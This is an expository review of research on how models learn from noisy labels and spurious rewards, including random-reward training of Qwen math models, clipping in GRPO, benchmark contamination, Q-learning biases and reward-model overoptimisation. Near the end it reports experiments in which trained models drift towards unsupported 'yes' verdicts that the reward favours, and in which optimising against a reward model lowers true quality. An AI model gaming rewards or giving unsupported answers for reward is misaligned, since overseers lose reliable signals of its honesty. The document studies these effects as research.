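Networks can also learn wrong labels before right ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on addition that wraps around after 112, like the hours on a clock, and the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones. The same happened with MNIST when every training step used the whole data set. Liu and Lu suggest that under this procedure each wrong label can influence the network more than each right one. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), many methods that clean up data automatically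 assume that the examples a network fits easily are probably correct. If a network fits the wrong answers first, such a method could keep the wrong examples.

### Wrong labels in language models

The early experiments established that one network can learn a rule and also memorise exceptions to it. Researchers now partly understand how it does both. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 sums, 5% of them false, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485). After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the false sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to reproduce the false first digits only after step 5,000. By the end, it had memorised the false sums and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

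The model was still doing the arithmetic. When Du and colleagues read its internal signals at the third of four layers, they found the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums. By the final layer, the memorised digit had almost entirely replaced it.

Du and colleagues found a similar dependence with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model could produce a memorised false answer without working out who Adam's mentor is. Yet erasing the mentor's identity from the model's internal signals made it considerably worse at producing that answer, so the memorised errors in these models depended on the rule. They deliberately chose a low error rate and expect the rule to break down if the rate rises far enough.

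A network trained on mostly wrong labels may still learn some of the rule, even when its answers don't show it. Liu and Lu trained a network on clock arithmetic with 80% of the answers wrong, and it did badly on new sums. But when they kept only the strongest repeating wave in each unit's connections, which encodes the rule for this kind of addition, accuracy on new sums was nearly perfect. This method requires knowing the rule's mathematical form in advance, so it offers little help with ordinary text.

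Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and a different family of small models, and estimated about 0.8. If the higher figure holds for a model with 8 billion parameters, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly two thousand times as much. Such a model cannot memorise most of its training text and has to rely on shared regularities, but it has ample capacity to memorise individual mistakes.

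Training on noise can even make a model predict less structure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a finished model, on random token sequences. The paper's benchmark for encoding one sequence is 704 bits, but Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, initially needed 1,068, presumably because its predictions favoured ordinary text. After training on the largest data set, it needed about 840 bits for random sequences it had never seen. By the paper's measure, the adapter had not memorised any sequence, but it had learned which tokens occur and how often.

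For developers, the practical question is how much wrong labels harm a model that has already learned from a great deal of text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three such models to tell positive reviews from negative ones after reversing some of the labels:

| Reversed labels | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
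| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Reversing 20% of the labels leaves J, the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, at 0.6, and reversing 40% leaves it at 0.2. The models performed well with 20% reversed but much worse with 40%. The individual figures may be unreliable, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels reversed than with none. Spelling mistakes in the reviews made almost no difference, probably because they left the right answer in place.

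In all these experiments, every wrong label affected the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), however, a wrong answer key can reinforce an error only if the model itself produces the wrong answer in the key, according to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026).

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

A model can also generalise well from features that look like noise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues took classifiers trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and repeatedly blanked out the pixel that mattered least to the classifier's confidence, until only 5% of the pixels (about 51) were left. A ResNet18 network classified 94.76% of these sparse pictures correctly, compared with 95.17% of the full photographs. Four people who classified a sample of the sparse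 pictures averaged 19.2% accuracy. Carter and colleagues call the network's behaviour overinterpretation, meaning that it finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

They argue that the pixels are nevertheless "valid statistical patterns" of the data set. To show this, they trained new networks on only the sparse pictures, and one of these, a ResNet18, classified 94.96% of the sparse test pictures correctly.

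This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trained network selected which pixels to keep. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the blanked-out area can itself reveal the class. Carter and colleagues' own figures suggest that something similar happened. ResNet20, a smaller network, scores 92.52% on full photographs but 94.88% when trained and tested on pixels selected by ResNet18. ResNet18 scores 95.17% on full photographs but drops to 92.53% with pixels selected by ResNet20. In both cases, the accuracy is close to what the network that selected the pixels scores on full photographs. The sparse pictures probably reveal that network's classification through the pixels' positions, colours or both.

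Pixels picked at random provide better evidence, because their selection cannot convey a judgement about the image. A ResNet18 trained on a random 5% of the pixels in each photograph classified 51.27% of new examples correctly, about five times the rate of guessing. A few scattered pixels therefore carry information about the class. Some of this information is easy to explain, since a patch of blue suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

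Whether such a pattern is spurious depends on the task. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the presence of a ruler in the photograph. Dermatologists had put rulers next to the spots they already suspected, so rulers were correlated with cancer in that collection. This pattern was real, whereas the random labels contained none. But it was irrelevant to the task of recognising cancer from the skin, because a ruler doesn't indicate whether the dermatologist's suspicion was right.

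A feature may be real even if people cannot make sense of it. For example, a classifier might detect a faint sign of cancer that no dermatologist has noticed. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because the four participants saw no training examples, whereas the retrained networks saw 50,000.

### Fresh data from the same source and from elsewhere

Testing a model on two kinds of new data separates these cases better than asking whether its features look sensible:

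| What the model has learned | New data from the same source | New data from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, by memory | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| A real pattern that is irrelevant to the task | Works | Fails where the pattern is missing |
| A pattern that bears on the task | Works | Works, if the new data preserve it |

Carter and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers later gathered in a similar way. ResNet18's accuracy on full photographs fell from 95.17% to 88.89%, so it kept about 93% of its advantage over guessing. With only randomly chosen pixels from each photograph, its accuracy fell from 51.27% to 39.45%, and it kept only about 71% of its advantage. Some of the information in those pixels therefore seems specific to the original collection. This evidence is modest because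 both collections come from the same large image repository and may share many of its quirks.

Test results can depend on which other source the data come from. Carter and colleagues tried to reduce overinterpretation by blanking out a random fifth of the pixels in every picture, during both training and testing. This raised ResNet18's accuracy on blurred and otherwise damaged photographs from 75.08% to 80.35%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 from 88.89% to 86.28%. The most informative source is one in which the suspected feature no longer accompanies the correct answer. For the skin-cancer classifier, that would be photographs of harmless moles with rulers beside them and of cancers without rulers.

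New data must also be absent from the model's training text, which is hard to guarantee because that text may include the answers to published tests. Even data that meets this condition will not reveal an isolated memorised error. Du and colleagues' model solved new sums almost perfectly, and testers would have found its mistake about 3012 + 2473 only by giving it that exact sum.

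## What random rewards do to a model

In Skinner's 1948 experiment on superstition, food arrived on a timer, and six of the eight pigeons developed a clear routine. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum. Skinner thought each bird happened to be making some movement when the food arrived. The food made that movement more frequent, so the bird was more likely to be making it when food next came.

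In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag published a repeat of the experiment in which they recorded in detail what the birds did between feedings. Soon after eating, different birds did different things, such as turning or pacing along a wall. As the next feeding approached, most of them pecked, although other movements had more often preceded the food earlier in training. Skinner's explanation does not account for this shared movement, because it relies on accidents that would differ from bird to bird. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that regular feeding brings out behaviour that pigeons already have for dealing with food.

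The same disagreement has come up over language models trained with random rewards. A lucky streak of rewards might create an arbitrary habit, which should differ between training runs. Or the training might bring out a habit the model already had, which should appear in every run.

### A learner with two choices

Suppose a learner picks action A with probability p and action B otherwise, and receives a reward R that does not depend on its pick. It stores its preference as the log-odds θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). After each trial it changes θ by

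Δθ = a · R · (choice − p),

where a is the step size and "choice" is 1 for A and 0 for B. This is a bare version of the rule behind most reinforcement learning of language models.

Let the step size and the reward both be 1. If the learner starts at p = 0.50 and happens to pick A, θ rises by 0.50 and p moves to 0.62. A second A adds 0.38 to θ and moves p to 0.71. After two trials, the learner is more than twice as likely to pick A as B, although B would have earned just as much.

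This looks like a slide towards certainty, but there is no such slide on average. At p = 0.62, the learner picks A 62% of the time and adds 0.38 to θ, and it picks B 38% of the time and subtracts 0.62. The two effects cancel. The same cancellation happens at every value of p, because the average of (choice − p) is always zero:

E[Δθ] = 0, and Var(Δθ) = a² · E[R²] · p(1 − p).

The variance is not zero, so θ wanders. Its steps are largest when p is near 0.5 and shrink as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.99, the learner picks B about once in a hundred trials, and a rewarded B only lowers p to 0.97. Once p is near 0 or 1, it therefore tends to stay there for a while, and the learner shows a firm preference that nothing justifies.

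With a fixed step size and bounded rewards, the preference will eventually reverse, though this may take far longer than any training run. θ behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game with bounded stakes, and the theory of such games implies that θ will cross any level infinitely often in both directions.

Other learning rules can lock a model into one action permanently. In *Beyond Variance Reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2021) showed that the natural policy gradient can settle on the worse of two actions for good if the learner subtracts too low a baseline from its rewards. In this example, the natural policy gradient divides the change in θ by p(1 − p). With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 on every trial and no baseline, the first pick of A moves p from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second moves it to 0.96. The chance of ever picking B shrinks so fast that the learner has about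 an 82% chance of repeating its first choice forever, even though the average change in θ is still zero. So even when rewards carry no information, whether they leave a lasting habit depends on the learning rule.

### Coin flips as a mathematics teacher

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models with random rewards. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built for mathematics. They trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sampling 16 answers to each question, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training. The table shows the improvement with each kind of reward.

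| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground truth** | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| **Majority vote** | Those matching the model's most common answer in 64 tries before training | 27.1 |
| **One example** | Correct answers, but to a single training question | 26.0 |
| **Incorrect** | Those matching a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| **Random** | Each answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
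| **Format** | Those with anything at all in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is strictly noise, because the others depend on what the model wrote. Even the incorrect reward may carry useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so reasoning that was mostly sound earned the reward. They also point out that an answer has to be readable to match anything, so the incorrect reward is partly a format reward.

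None of this applies when a coin flip decides the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so it penalises the answers that received no reward. If the model was often right, most of both the rewarded and the penalised answers were correct, so the model's accuracy can't by itself explain why random rewards helped.

The exact odds made little difference. Shao and colleagues also rewarded answers with probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1%, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points in each case. A probability of zero changed nothing, as one would expect. A probability of 0.1% can still have an effect because the updates it produces are large, though rare. With 16 answers per question, about one question in 63 has a rewarded answer, and the other questions produce no update. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a single rewarded answer gets an advantage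 of +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each.

Few models responded in this way. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with random rewards, but only after about 100 training steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every kind of reward except the random one. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models mostly didn't improve or got worse with spurious rewards. Qwen models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning hardly improved even with correct rewards.

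### A low starting score

There is good reason to doubt that 49.4% was a fair measure of what the model could do before training, so the 21.4-point improvement may be less impressive than it looks. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with a paragraph of "lorem ipsum", the mock-Latin filler that designers use, accuracy rose to 68.8% without any change to the model's parameters. That is only two points below the 70.8% it reached after 300 steps of training with random rewards. Shao and colleagues note that other irrelevant prompts do not always help.

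Three more conventional prompts scored between 55.8% and 63.2%. The readability of the answers did not fully explain the difference. The prompt with the most readable answers (93.1%) scored 61.6%, while lorem ipsum scored higher with 84.1% readable.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced part of the problem to the chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had not been trained on conversations in this format, scored much higher without the template. Most of its apparent gain from random rewards disappeared when measured against that higher starting score, because the training had largely taught it to cope with the template.

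Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Oertell and colleagues (2025) go further. They attribute the gains to heuristics in the algorithm and artefacts of evaluation, according to a summary in Chen, Li and colleagues' *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In Oertell and colleagues' own experiments, random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

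The low starting score explains why the model had so much room to improve, but not why random rewards would improve it. In the two-action example, random rewards were equally likely to push the learner towards either action. Something in the model's training must have broken that symmetry.

### How clipping favours what is already likely

The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, offered clipping, a feature of GRPO, as a conjectured explanation and left the exact mechanism to later work. In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues present clipping as their explanation.

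GRPO generates a batch of answers and then updates the model several times before generating the next batch. In these experiments it made eight updates per batch. For each token in an answer, the algorithm tracks the ratio

ρ = (the token's probability now) / (its probability when the model wrote the answer).

With A as the answer's advantage, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

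where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The purpose is to stop the model from changing too much on the basis of one batch. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down.

Random rewards produce positive and negative advantages that average out to zero. As long as both count, they cancel, just as they did for the two-action learner. Clipping stops one or the other from counting:

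| Ratio ρ | Positive advantages | Negative advantages | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Count | Ignored | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Count | Count | None |
| Above 1.2 | Ignored | Count | Down |

So far, this only pulls each token back towards its old probability. The bias arises because no probability can exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it can get the upward push but never the downward one. The same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, and a small random change can take it past that and trigger the downward push. Training therefore makes the tokens the model was already likely to write even more likely.

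Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. It wrote a plausible output itself and often got it right. For example, when asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, gave the "output" as 10.816653826391969, and correctly converted this to 3√13. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to up to 95.6%.

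The same explanation covers the models that did not improve. Most of the Llama and OLMo2 models wrote no code, so clipping had no coding habit to strengthen. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of those without code, so strengthening its habit would not help.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by making each answer begin "Let's solve this using Python". Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell from 36.8% to 15.2% in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, rewarding the same word ruined the model's arithmetic, so the effect of such a reward evidently depends on the task and on what the model does when it starts writing code.

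The increase in code explains only about half of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same while the share with code rose to 95.6%, overall accuracy would have reached only about 59.5%. Less repetition may explain some of the rest. The untrained model often got stuck repeating itself, and rewarding it only for avoiding this also raised its score.

### Turning clipping off

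Shao and colleagues tested whether the gain depends on clipping by removing clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted the clipping step from the code. In the other two, they changed one of two batch sizes so that the model was updated only once per batch, which keeps ρ at 1, so nothing is clipped. Random rewards improved accuracy in runs with different random seeds when clipping was on, but produced no meaningful improvement on average when it was off.

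The methods gave different results, which the average doesn't show. The runs with altered batch sizes stayed roughly where they were, but they had an eighth as many updates, so they might not have had enough to move far. The runs with the clipping step deleted had the full number of updates, and their results varied widely, with some reaching high accuracy and others getting worse. We would expect this from the two-action example, where there is no average direction but the variance is large. These runs come closest to Skinner's account, since their outcomes depended on luck.

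Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping causes the gains. They derive an upper limit on its effect under random rewards and conclude that it supplies no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers the model's entropy, so its answers become less varied and more confident. But they find that lower entropy does not by itself make a model more accurate.

Part of this is compatible with the clipping explanation, which doesn't require the algorithm to have any information about which answers are right. A model that grows more confident will do better if the method it uses most often is a good one, and worse if it isn't. But Chen and colleagues say that neither clipping nor lower entropy caused the improvements they saw, whereas the experiments with clipping removed suggest that it mattered in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Only the runs with the clipping step deleted make a fair comparison,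 and they were too erratic to be decisive.

### Remembering the answers

Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test, MATH-500, whose problems and solutions appear on many websites. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one case, the related model Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which was about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

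On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. When given 60% of each question from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model could complete 20% of the 2024 problems but none from 2025. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised its score by 10.2 points on the 2024 exam, while the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on the 2025 exam. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the model had memorized the older problems.

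Wu and colleagues combine this explanation with clipping. The tokens of a memorised answer tend to have high probabilities, and clipping favours high-probability tokens. For new problems, typical probabilities are closer to 0.5. A token at 0.5 has clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates seldom take it past either one, so clipping has little net effect on it.

They tested the idea on arithmetic that could not have appeared in the model's training text. A program generated expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, and the model trained on 700 of them. Because the answers have long decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for being close:

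reward = 1 − ½ · min(|error|, 1) − ½ · min(|error| / |true value|, 1).

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually outscored the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, it was unstable and made only small gains on expressions with five steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to learning the answer format. The gains faded on expressions with ten steps. When they reversed the rewards, so that better answers earned less, performance collapsed.

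Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory and not from mathematical ability. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the new problems are also of a different kind. They require long decimal calculations without a calculator, and writing Python that nobody runs may not help much with those. A fairer test would use new problems of the same kind, and Shao and colleagues report something close to this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still got benchmark questions right after they changed the numbers, which it could not have done by remembering the original answers. But when they told the same problem as a different story, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised some particular solutions and also a way of solving problems that look familiar.

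### Looking for memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the trained model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the perplexity of the answers to MATH-500 fell while that of the full text rose. They take this to mean the model was getting worse at language in general and better at jumping straight to stored answers. In Llama, both perplexities rose.

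They also copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the untrained model then got the right answer. This worked well up to layers 18 to 20 and abruptly stopped at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the memorised answer in those middle layers. They report that strengthening or weakening certain units there raises or lowers its score on contaminated tests.

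These findings are clearer about where the training had its effect than about whether the effect was memory. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked in these internal tests if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition also includes questions the model had newly worked out or had merely begun to answer in a readable format. The perplexity measurements come from runs with incorrect rewards. Those rewards depend on what the model writes, so the measurements may not apply to rewards assigned by coin flip.

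The results on one benchmark, MinervaMath, are also hard to explain by memory. Yan and colleagues chose MinervaMath as a contaminated test because scores on it changed so much. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 60% of each problem, the model completed only 0.37% of the problems. Either the model remembered solutions but not the questions, or a large gain does not require memorised problems.

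Results on LiveMathBench suggest a second cause. Scores rose slightly, with gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to format and to abilities the model already had.

### Gains beyond the suspect benchmark

Chen and colleagues report similar gains in models from the Llama family and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They therefore dispute the view that only contaminated Qwen models benefit. They propose an explanation based on reward misalignment, which is how much the rewards differ from those a correct verifier would have given.

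A short calculation shows why misalignment should matter less for some models than for others. Suppose c of the 16 answers to a question are correct. If we add up the rewards of the correct answers after subtracting the group average from each, a perfect verifier gives a total of

c(16 − c)/16

in their favour. Coin flips give zero on average. With 8 correct answers, random rewards therefore cost the model a push of 4 in the right direction, but with 14 correct answers they cost only 1.75. The random variation around zero shrinks too, from a standard deviation of 1 to about 0.66. A model that already answers most questions correctly has less to lose from random rewards.

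This arithmetic can explain why a strong model loses less from random rewards, but not why it would improve, because the average push towards correct answers is still zero. An improvement needs some further asymmetry, such as one from clipping or the answer format.

Chen and colleagues' results also conflict directly with those of Shao and colleagues, whose Llama models did not benefit. The choice of models may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a stronger model, and this training could give a Llama model the kind of useful habit that the original lacked. Their experiments also rely mainly on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found little sign that Llama3.1-8B had memorised it, but a distilled version could have learned the problems from the stronger model. Gains on newly written problems would be much stronger evidence.

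### Structure from noise, or structure already there

More than one of these explanations can be right, because they concern different questions. Clipping may be why training on random rewards pushes the model in a particular direction, and code and memorised answers may be what that training strengthens. The low starting score affects how much of the result counts as an improvement.

| Observation | Low starting score | Clipping and existing habits | Memorised answers |
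|---|---|---|---|
| **Random rewards help on MATH-500** | Explains the size, not the direction | Explains it | Explains it, if clipping or something similar triggers recall |
| **Lorem ipsum helps almost as much** | Explains it | No, since it involves no training | Possibly, if the prompt makes recall easier |
| **Little gain on AIME 2025** | No | Only if the habit is less useful there | Explains it |
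| **No average gain without clipping** | No | Explains it | Only in combination with clipping |
| **Llama 3 and OLMo2 rarely gain** | Unclear | Explains it | Explains it for Llama3.1-8B |
| **MinervaMath gains despite few completions** | Possibly | Explains it | Poorly |

On this evidence, noise produced the main result mostly by bringing out structure that was already in the model. The coin flips differed in every run, yet the runs with clipping ended with similar results. The flips did not favour Python over prose, so that preference must have come from pretraining and the training algorithm. This is more like the pigeons that all ended up pecking than the pigeons that each developed their own ritual.

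The runs without clipping, by contrast, gave results that varied from seed to seed, as we would expect if chance had strengthened whatever the model happened to be doing. These runs are the best candidates for superstition in a language model, but their published results are mostly accuracy scores. To show that a run had produced an arbitrary habit, researchers would have to identify the habit and check that other runs lacked it.

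Random rewards also seem unable to teach a skill that the model lacks. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) compared a working checker with a "lottery" that gave rewards at random. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. They earned a fixed reward for answering yes, with no proof required, and a larger one for answering no, but only if the checker accepted their supporting argument. In the lottery version, the larger reward came at random, as often as the untrained model's arguments would have passed the checker, so the average reward was the same in both versions at the start.

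Bottman and Oblomkov set the rewards so that the unproved claim initially earned about 5% more. In all four runs with the checker, the model first drifted towards that claim even when it was false, but its arguments also improved and began to earn more. It ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the statements that did not follow. In all four lottery runs, the model settled on the unproved claim, and the validity of its arguments did not change. The lottery's average reward depended on the verdict, so it was not pure noise, and the model learned that difference. It could not learn to argue better, because better arguments earned nothing extra.

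In the Qwen experiments, the observers may therefore have seen a false pattern where the model did not. Writing code really was associated with correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so training on random rewards strengthened a habit that did go with success on that test. But a researcher who saw the score rise might have concluded that the reward had taught the model mathematics. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that train models with very little reliable feedback, one using majority votes on the test questions and the other using a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the other models they tested.

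The version of *Spurious Rewards* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends testing on several model families and adding a run with spurious rewards as a control. With such a control, the apparent benefit of correct rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 would have been 7.7 points instead of 29.1.

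## Choosing what a noisy score rates highest

A feedback score usually reflects partly the quality of an answer and partly error. Picking the answer with the highest score favours both good answers and answers with large positive errors, so the chosen answer tends to be worse than its score suggests.

Suppose a learner must choose among ten actions that all have a true value of zero, and its estimate of each value has an independent standard normal error (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. The action with that estimate looks better than the rest only because of error. With 100 such actions, the highest estimate averages 2.51. Averaging 100 independent estimates of each of the ten actions reduces the 1.54 to 0.15.

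Researchers who compare models have the same problem. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 50% and each answers its own set of 500 questions, the best will score about 53.4% on average. Anyone who looks only at that score will see an apparent improvement that is due to chance.

Usually the candidates do differ in quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

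s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When the variances of quality and error are equal, the expected quality at score s is s/2, so half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. With both variances at 1, the highest of ten scores averages 2.18, of which 1.09 is quality and 1.09 is error. Choosing the top score is still sensible, because a random choice would have an average quality of zero, but the score overstates the quality to expect by a factor of two.

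Small errors matter most when candidates are nearly tied, a case Xu (2025) analyses mathematically in *The Policy Cliff*. If two answers deserve rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, an error of 0.02 in favour of the second reverses the choice. The loss in reward is tiny, but the answers may differ greatly in ways the reward ignores, such as whether the reasoning is sound. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, makes the switch between answers gradual. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the model would pick the first answer 52.5% of the time without the error and 47.5% of the time with it. However, it would pick the worse answer about half the time in both cases.

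### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method, older than today's language models, that estimates how much future reward will follow each action in each state. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state, the learner moves its estimate for that action towards

r + γ · (the highest estimate among the actions available next),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. If the next state offers the ten worthless actions above and γ is 0.9, the learner values the step leading there at about 1.39 instead of 0. It would take that step in preference to a certain reward of 1. The inflated value then enters the estimate for the step before that.

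This is maximisation bias. To address it, *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed keeping two sets of estimates based on separate experience. One set determines the action and the other supplies its value. The second set's errors don't affect the choice, so in this example its estimate for the chosen action correctly averages zero.

Van Hasselt showed that the double estimator can underestimate the value of the best action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with standard normal errors, the higher of two ordinary estimates averages 1.20, above the true maximum of 1. With the double estimator, the better action has the higher estimate in the first set only 76% of the time, so the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76. Van Hasselt also showed that Double Q-learning still converges to the best policy.

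Fifteen years later, *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive. The bias can last throughout training because the learner keeps updating its estimates from other imperfect estimates. GRPO, the algorithm from the random-reward experiments, avoids this feedback loop because it does not estimate the value of the next step.

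### Plans that no policy can carry out

Q-learning can also go wrong when every reward is exact. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) identified an error they call delusional bias, which arises when a learner combines values that depend on choices it cannot make together.

A learner can either take a certain reward of 12 or walk through two rooms. In room A, going left gives a reward of 10 and going right gives nothing. In room B, right gives 10 and left gives nothing. Going left in A and right in B would give 20, but this learner stores only one number for each room and one bonus for each direction. Each direction's bonus is the same in both rooms, so the learner prefers the same direction in both and can get at most 10 from the two rooms.

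It can nevertheless come to value the rooms at 20, even without any discounting:

1. Training on room B teaches it that right is worth 10 and left is worth 0.
2. Training on room A then values left at 20, which is 10 now plus the 10 that the best action in room B should bring. Right is worth only 10. Fitting these values makes left the preferred direction in both rooms.
3. The learner now expects 20 from entering the rooms, so it gives up the certain 12. It goes left twice and earns 10.

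Training on room B again only switches the preference to right in both rooms. That also earns 10, while the estimate stays at 20. Keeping two sets of estimates would not help, because luck did not inflate any of these numbers.

Lu and colleagues propose storing each value together with the choices it assumes, in what they call an information set. The learner combines values only if one policy it can represent would make all the assumed choices. In the example, it would reject the estimate of 20, keep separate estimates of 10 for "left in both rooms" and "right in both rooms", and take the 12. They prove that this removes the bias and that the number of information sets grows only polynomially.

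The method is still too expensive for large neural networks, according to Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, because it must test consistency exactly and track every consistent combination of choices. They add a penalty instead. If an earlier update assumed action a in state s, the penalty is

Σ max(0, Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)),

added up over the other actions a′. In the example, step 1 assumed that the learner would go right in room B, but after step 2 it rates left 10 points higher there, so the penalty is 10. This discourages the contradiction without forbidding it.

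The penalty improved results on a variety of Atari games, in both ordinary and double Q-learning. The improvement in double Q-learning supports treating delusional bias and maximisation bias as separate problems. Su and colleagues note that delusional bias may not arise in policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, so there is no reason to assume that language models trained with GRPO have it.

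### When a reward model's score stops tracking quality

Training a language model against a reward model is also a search for high scores, among far more than ten candidates. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the consequences using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose, peaked and fell. When they simply picked the best of n answers, the stand-in's score followed

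d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the choice has shifted the distribution of answers. The constant α describes the initial benefit and β the damage, so the peak comes at d = α/(2β).

When errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, quality makes up the same share of the winner's score however many candidates there are, so these errors would not produce such a fall. Rare but enormous errors can cause one. Suppose one answer in 1,000, good or bad, receives an error so large that it beats every answer without such an error, and these errors vary so much in size that the answer with the largest always wins, whatever its quality.

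| Answers to choose from | Winner's average quality with normal errors | Winner's average quality with rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| **100** | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| **1,000** | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| **10,000** | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The enormous errors rarely occur among ten answers, but among 10,000, one of them almost always determines which answer scores highest. That answer is then no better than a random pick. Distributions in which extreme values are this prominent are called heavy-tailed.

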